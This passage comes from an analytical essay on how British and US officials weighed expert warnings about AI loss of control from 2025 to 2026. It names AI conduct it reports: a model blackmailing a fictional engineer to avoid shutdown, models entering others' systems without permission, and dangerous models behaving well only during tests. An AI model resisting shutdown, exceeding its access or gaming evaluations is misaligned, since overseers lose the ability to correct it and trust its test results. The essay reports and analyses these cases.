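### Bengio's report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review and had Bengio chair it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full *International AI Safety Report*, which came out in January 2025. They agreed that existing systems were not capable enough to pose a risk of loss of control, but disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others saw a modest chance of it that deserved attention because the outcome would be so serious. The experts recommended no particular policies.

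This was a large improvement on the White House report of 2016, which had announced a consensus without naming anyone who shared it. An official who read Bengio's report could see that experts disagreed and roughly how. In October 2024 the European Commission also picked Bengio to chair one of the groups drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI. A sceptic might still object to the choice of Bengio, and the appointments did give one man's judgment a formal role in government.

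### Westminster, December 2025 to January 2026

Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a Lords debate on superintelligence on 8 January 2026. In the transcript published by Westminster Brief, he first cited the head of MI5, who had warned of AI systems that might "evade human oversight and control", and then Nobel Prize winners, leading AI scientists and company heads. He thanked ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, for helping him prepare. Another peer said the people issuing warnings "cannot be dismissed as Luddites or technophobes", because they had built the technology. A third said that when the executives of AI companies were worried, everyone else should be too.

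The case rested mostly on the names of the practitioners who supported it, as the other side's had in 2016. Fairfax did touch on the premise about resisting correction, saying that such machines "simply would not allow us to pull the plug out", but he cited the film *Ex Machina* instead of explaining why. Ten years earlier, a film had made it easy for witnesses to dismiss the danger.

He also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. In a 2023 interview, Amodei had given those odds for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, including through wars and misuse by people. The politician's version was stronger than the expert's, much as the briefing for Congress had turned "at least decades" into "many decades".

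Fairfax asked ministers to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, to prevent its development in Britain and to seek an international ban. The minister who replied agreed to none of these. He accepted that AI had become a matter of national security, noted that some experts expected general AI by 2030, and said most AI should be regulated at the point of use. So the government acknowledged the practitioners' warning but did not adopt the policy that peers thought followed from it.

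Only one speaker began from "some scepticism". She said there was a great deal of hype about general AI. She too appealed to experts, saying that growing numbers of them thought language models would never reach it without some form of physical body.

On 26 January peers questioned another minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, about superintelligence (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). She said people still debated how to define it and whether anyone could achieve it. Lord Clement-Jones's committee had described many hopes and fears about AI as "out of kilter with reality" in 2018. He now asked how the government could "credibly claim to be taking superintelligence seriously" when it had not even published a consultation. Baroness Harding asked for a commission like Mary Warnock's on embryology, the model four research groups had proposed to MPs in 2016. Lloyd answered that the AI Security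 Institute was already looking at the science and its implications, but she did not say whether the government would consider a commission.

On 17 December 2025, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned two American professors. The committee's *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) records that the chair opened by quoting Stephen Hawking. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, brought Eliezer Yudkowsky's latest book, which someone had posted to him. He had never heard of the author, but the actor Stephen Fry recommended the book on its back cover. Swayne asked the witnesses how worried they were on a scale of one to ten.

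Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said 11. Ethan Mollick, who studies the effects of AI on work and education at the Wharton business school, said four or five. Yampolskiy later remarked that their average was about eight. That is correct if Mollick said five, but the answers expressed alarm and doubt, so averaging them doesn't produce an estimate of the risk. Mollick gave the committee better guidance when he said that he had no way to measure the risk of a destructive superintelligence, and that his five should not stop them from listening to "the 11s".

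Yampolskiy argued that no company had published even a rigorous blog post explaining how it would control a superintelligent system. He said companies could earn their billions from narrow tools such as DeepMind's protein-folding program, and that regulators might distinguish general projects from narrow ones by their training data, since a general system needs data about nearly everything. He based his timeline on prediction markets, which put general AI between 2027 and 2030. Members asked how to stop superintelligence and whether to build a bunker, but nobody asked why a superintelligent machine would be hostile or indifferent to people. MPs had not asked this in 2016 either, when the witnesses were more reassuring.

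### From reputations to tests

Government testing bodies give officials an alternative to choosing between eminent people. Britain had no such body when MPs questioned Jennings in 2016. It set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The minister in the Fairfax debate said that by January 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and its findings had helped companies strengthen their safeguards. The institute was also distributing up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems controllable.

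Tests can settle some disputes that used to depend on reputation. Officials can now find out, for example, whether a model can write a working cyberattack. Tests have also produced evidence about models' goals. One peer described an experiment in which an Anthropic model tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was going to shut it down. The experiment shows that a trained system can resist being switched off without anyone having told it to, a possibility that LeCun's joke about testosterone had made sound absurd. It doesn't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use, because the researchers invented the situation and designed it to leave the model few other options.

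A good result is harder to interpret. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. In this invented example, safe models pass a test 95 percent of the time and dangerous ones 20 percent. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.023

or about 2 percent. But if a dangerous model can recognise the test and behave well until it is over, it will also pass 95 percent of the time. The chance then stays at 10 percent, and the official has learned nothing. Bostrom's treacherous turn is a prediction that this will happen with sufficiently capable systems, so more testing of the same kind can't refute it.

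Personal authority has therefore shifted to the institute's testers more than it has disappeared. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath quoted the institute's warning that the worst case could be a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". That warning is the testers' judgment about the future, not something their tests measured. Peers cited it alongside a warning from MI5. The institute also depends on companies for access to their models, and British ministers have signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI.

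In the United States, outsiders can't see the standard because the White House kept its August framework secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump in September to publish the framework. When a test is unpublished, the public has to trust the tester, much as it has to trust an expert who doesn't explain an opinion.

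### The White House Accord

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the leading AI companies to slow down. He warned that rapid advances now posed an existential threat, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026). Altman and Elon Musk supported a slowdown. Trump refused within two days, arguing that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. *Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and Dario Amodei All Asked to Be Slowed* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes him blaming "very negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen".

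This is the clearest case of an official declining to defer. In 2016 the White House quoted Amodei at length on accidents with a cleaning robot. Ten years later he ran one of the leading AI companies and was warning of a much larger danger, and the president told reporters it wouldn't happen.

Yet on 29 September Trump, Amodei, Musk and the leaders of four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It opens by stating a belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It then sets out four layers of control: monitoring inside the company, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The terms do not mention extinction or rest on any scientist's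 opinion, survey or estimate of the danger.

The accord's commitments reflect recent accidents. The signatories promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this wording with a series of company disclosures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other people's systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties.

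So Trump rejected the builders' judgment of how dangerous their technology was, but trusted them to manage it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "police yourselves". Amodei called the accord only "a start". The same week, news outlets reported that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list remote dangers in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is.

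Officials asked for expert advice after the accord. On 15 October the White House's AI task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). By December the companies had agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the year and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

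### Who calls whom unscientific

Some critics still consider general AI a myth, or at least think the idea of AI beyond human control has no scientific basis. Bareis and his colleagues read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk to assess the evidence. They found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", speculative calculations of tipping points, and many authors who defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or self-awareness. Hardly any of the papers discussed the electricity, companies and laws that a runaway AI would depend on.

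Much of this criticism is deserved, and it is a useful warning to officials who assume that a published paper must be sound. But the reviewers left out books, blogs and other work without peer review, though they say such work dominates the debate. Bostrom's argument doesn't need a conscious machine, so papers that assume one can't discredit it. The reviewers also concede that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, which would make LeCun's confidence no more scientific than Yampolskiy's.

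AlgorithmWatch's objection is about arithmetic. Loi and his colleagues complain that a small, invented probability can outweigh every present concern once someone multiplies it by all future generations. With a 1 percent chance of extinction and 100 trillion future people, the expected loss is

0.01 × 10¹⁴ = 10¹² lives

or more than 100 times the present population of the world. No hospital or civil-rights law can compete with that. They add that these probabilities are personal judgments collected from experts, quite unlike the frequencies of coin tosses, and that a loss of human rights could also lead to disaster by weakening democracies until they can't cooperate. These are good reasons to distrust the enormous totals. They do less damage to the ordinary case for concern, because a 1 percent chance of killing the 8 billion people alive now is already equivalent to 80 million deaths. Loi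 and his colleagues would still want to know where the 1 percent came from, and no official has had a good answer.

By 2025, people worried about AI were criticizing how its practitioners approached the problem. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a manifesto from each of three camps. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, tends to dismiss his cautious critics as "Luddites" or "communists" and associates them with *Terminator*. MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, accuses AI laboratories and the research community of failing to approach the problem "in an effective and serious way". The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru, rejects both visions of the future and wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. Three manifestos are a small sample, but MIRI's criticism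 reverses the complaint Rodney Brooks made in 2014, that the people worried about AI didn't work in it.
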